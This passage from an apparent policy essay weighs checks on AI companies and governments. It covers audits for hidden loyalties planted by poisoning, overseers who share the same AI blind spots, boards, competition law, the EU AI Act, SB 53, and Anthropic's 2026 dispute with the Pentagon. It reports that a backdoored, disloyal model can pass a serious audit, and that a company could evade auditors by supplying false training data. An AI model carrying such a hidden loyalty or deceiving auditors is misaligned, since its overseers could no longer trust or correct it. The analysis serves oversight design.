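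Someone who planted far fewer examples could be harder to catch. Other researchers have found that around 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple trigger in a model with up to 13 billion parameters. If those documents were hidden among 100 million, an auditor who read 100,000 at random would have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one. An AI could read all 100 million, but the auditors would then have to trust that AI.

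These models were small and their loyalty was crude, so we can't infer from the results how well audits would work on a frontier model. But the results show that a model can pass a serious interview and still be disloyal. A company could defeat a better audit by giving auditors false training data. To prevent this, companies would have to keep tamper-proof records during training, and someone outside the company would need the power to inspect them.

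### Dividing control among several overseers

Suppose three overseers watch a company, and each misses a given abuse 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

But if all three rely on the same AI to read the company's records, they may miss exactly the same things, and the chance that all three miss an abuse could be as high as 10%. If only half of each overseer's misses come from a blind spot in the shared AI, all three will still miss the abuse about 5% of the time, and hiring a fourth overseer will hardly help. The overseers should therefore use AI from different developers, and each should do some of the work without AI.

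Independence also has a drawback when any one overseer can block a decision. If each of the three wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate decisions, together they will block about 14%. That would be very frustrating for an army or a company in a hurry, and would give its leaders a defensible reason to demand fewer overseers.

Outside evaluators can stop abuses that depend on secrecy, such as training a model with a hidden loyalty. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how they supervise it and what goes wrong. They note that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use only for their own research or don't specify what to report. A company can shut evaluators out when they become inconvenient, unless they have a legal right to access. A government could also pressure evaluators, particularly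 if it pays or licenses them.

Employees may notice things that evaluators miss. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. Courts can enforce these rules after a violation, but an employee may still reasonably fear for her career. A company can also prevent a report by not telling her what it is doing, which will be easier if AI does most of the research.

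Company boards are another check, and OpenAI's shows how fragile they can be. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days, with most of the board replaced. Employees could use the same leverage against a chief executive who was planning something terrible. An automated company would have no such employees, so its board would need to control the computers to enforce its decisions.

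Competition law can stop a dominant company from buying its rivals or using its position to drive them out of the market. Regulators and courts enforce it and can order a company to sell parts of itself. But cases take years, and American law generally allows a company to win a monopoly by making a better product. Competition law therefore offers little protection against a lead that comes from automated research. A government can also drop a case against a friendly company or start one against an unfriendly one. And companies that agreed to slow down for safety might be breaking competition law.

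### The laws and promises that exist

The European Union has some of the strongest legal powers over AI companies. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission enforce rules on general-purpose models, including those behind all of today's leading chatbots. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that wants European customers can't easily ignore these powers.

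But the Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so a company that kept its best model for its own use abroad might never be subject to it. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission couldn't use it to stop a European government from automating its army.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with making biological weapons and AI that escapes its developer's control, but it might not cover a chief executive who used an obedient AI to take over a government. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but a fine of that size wouldn't deter someone who expected to control the courts.

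American companies have made broader promises, but these are not legally binding. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Its main value may be that a company now has to explain itself if it refuses to hire an auditor.

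In the same month, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could see far more than an auditor who only talks to a finished model. The shared pledge also helps because neither competitor has to fear that the other will gain by staying secret, though either company can withdraw.

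Anthropic has withdrawn a safety promise before. It used to say that it would pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker policy of pausing only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A defender could fairly say that a pause by one company achieves little if less careful ones carry on, but Anthropic could have foreseen this when it made the promise. This is another example of the commitment problem, because the promise was easy to make when the danger was distant and Anthropic weakened it as it became harder to keep.

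### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 tested whether a company could limit what a state does with the company's AI. The US Department of Defense had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic didn't allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree.

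Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he thought today's AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that the law on surveillance hadn't caught up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

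The department replied that it had no interest in doing either, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to letting a company dictate the terms on which the military makes decisions.

About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

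The department had a serious argument. American voters can remove their president but not Anthropic's chief executive. If a supplier can decide which military operations are acceptable, it has some of the power that people fear AI companies will acquire. A general also needs to know that his systems won't stop working in the middle of a war because someone at Anthropic disapproves. And if existing law allows too much surveillance, Congress is the proper body to change it.

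But Anthropic declined to sell a product for two purposes, which companies are normally free to do. It didn't claim a right to command the army, and the department was free to buy from someone else. Congress can take years to respond to a new technology, and a government could do a great deal of lawful surveillance in the meantime. The department also said it didn't want to do these things, which made its demand harder to understand. If that was true, accepting the limits would have had little effect on it, apart from setting a precedent.

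Anthropic seems to have the stronger case on the narrow question of whether it could refuse, and the department seems to have the stronger case on who should set the limits in the long run. A government that doesn't like a supplier's terms can stop buying from it. Punishing the supplier goes much further, because it warns every other company not to refuse.

The dispute also shows how weak a company's refusal is as a restraint on a state. Judge Lin could stop the government from punishing Anthropic, but she couldn't make it accept Anthropic's terms. OpenAI said its own agreement contained similar protections. But in the wording it published, the ban on directing autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or the department's own policy required human control, and the department can rewrite that policy.

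### Binding one side can strengthen the other

Buying AI from several companies protects a government against one supplier's secret loyalty, but it also makes it easier for the government to find a supplier that will do something improper. If each company independently refuses an improper request 80% of the time, the chance that all of them refuse falls from 80% with one company to about 41% (0.8⁴) with four. Legal limits that apply to every supplier would remove this weakness, because the government couldn't escape them by changing supplier.

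A government can also use its power to restrain AI companies to coerce them. If it can inspect models, license them and order their withdrawal, it can stop a reckless chief executive, but it can also demand that a company remove a safeguard, or favour a company that supports the president. The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can cut off a product that many people rely on. A would-be dictator could use that power against a company that refused to help him.

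Restraining governments can strengthen the companies that supply their AI. If the law forbade officials to override the limits a supplier sets on its AI, a president would find it harder to turn the army's AI against the public, but the supplier's chief executive might be able to disable the army. A ban on state-owned models would protect people from a government monopoly by making the government depend on private companies' models.

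*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that AI policy should keep track of these shifts in power. It treats people, the state, companies and certain advanced AI systems as four actors, and calls for checks and balances among all four. Counting AI as an actor is debatable, since an obedient model adds to its owner's power rather than having its own. But the approach avoids the common mistake of assuming that power taken from a company goes to the public, when it often goes to whoever runs the regulator.

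The best way to avoid this is to give the new powers to bodies that neither the president nor the companies control. For example, a regulator might need a court's approval to withdraw a model, and evaluators might report to the legislature and the public as well as to ministers. Companies and officials could still conspire, but they would have to do it in view of people who could object. Those people would also need a way to enforce their decisions. If a company refused a judge's order to hand over its training records, for example, someone would have to go into the data centre and take them.
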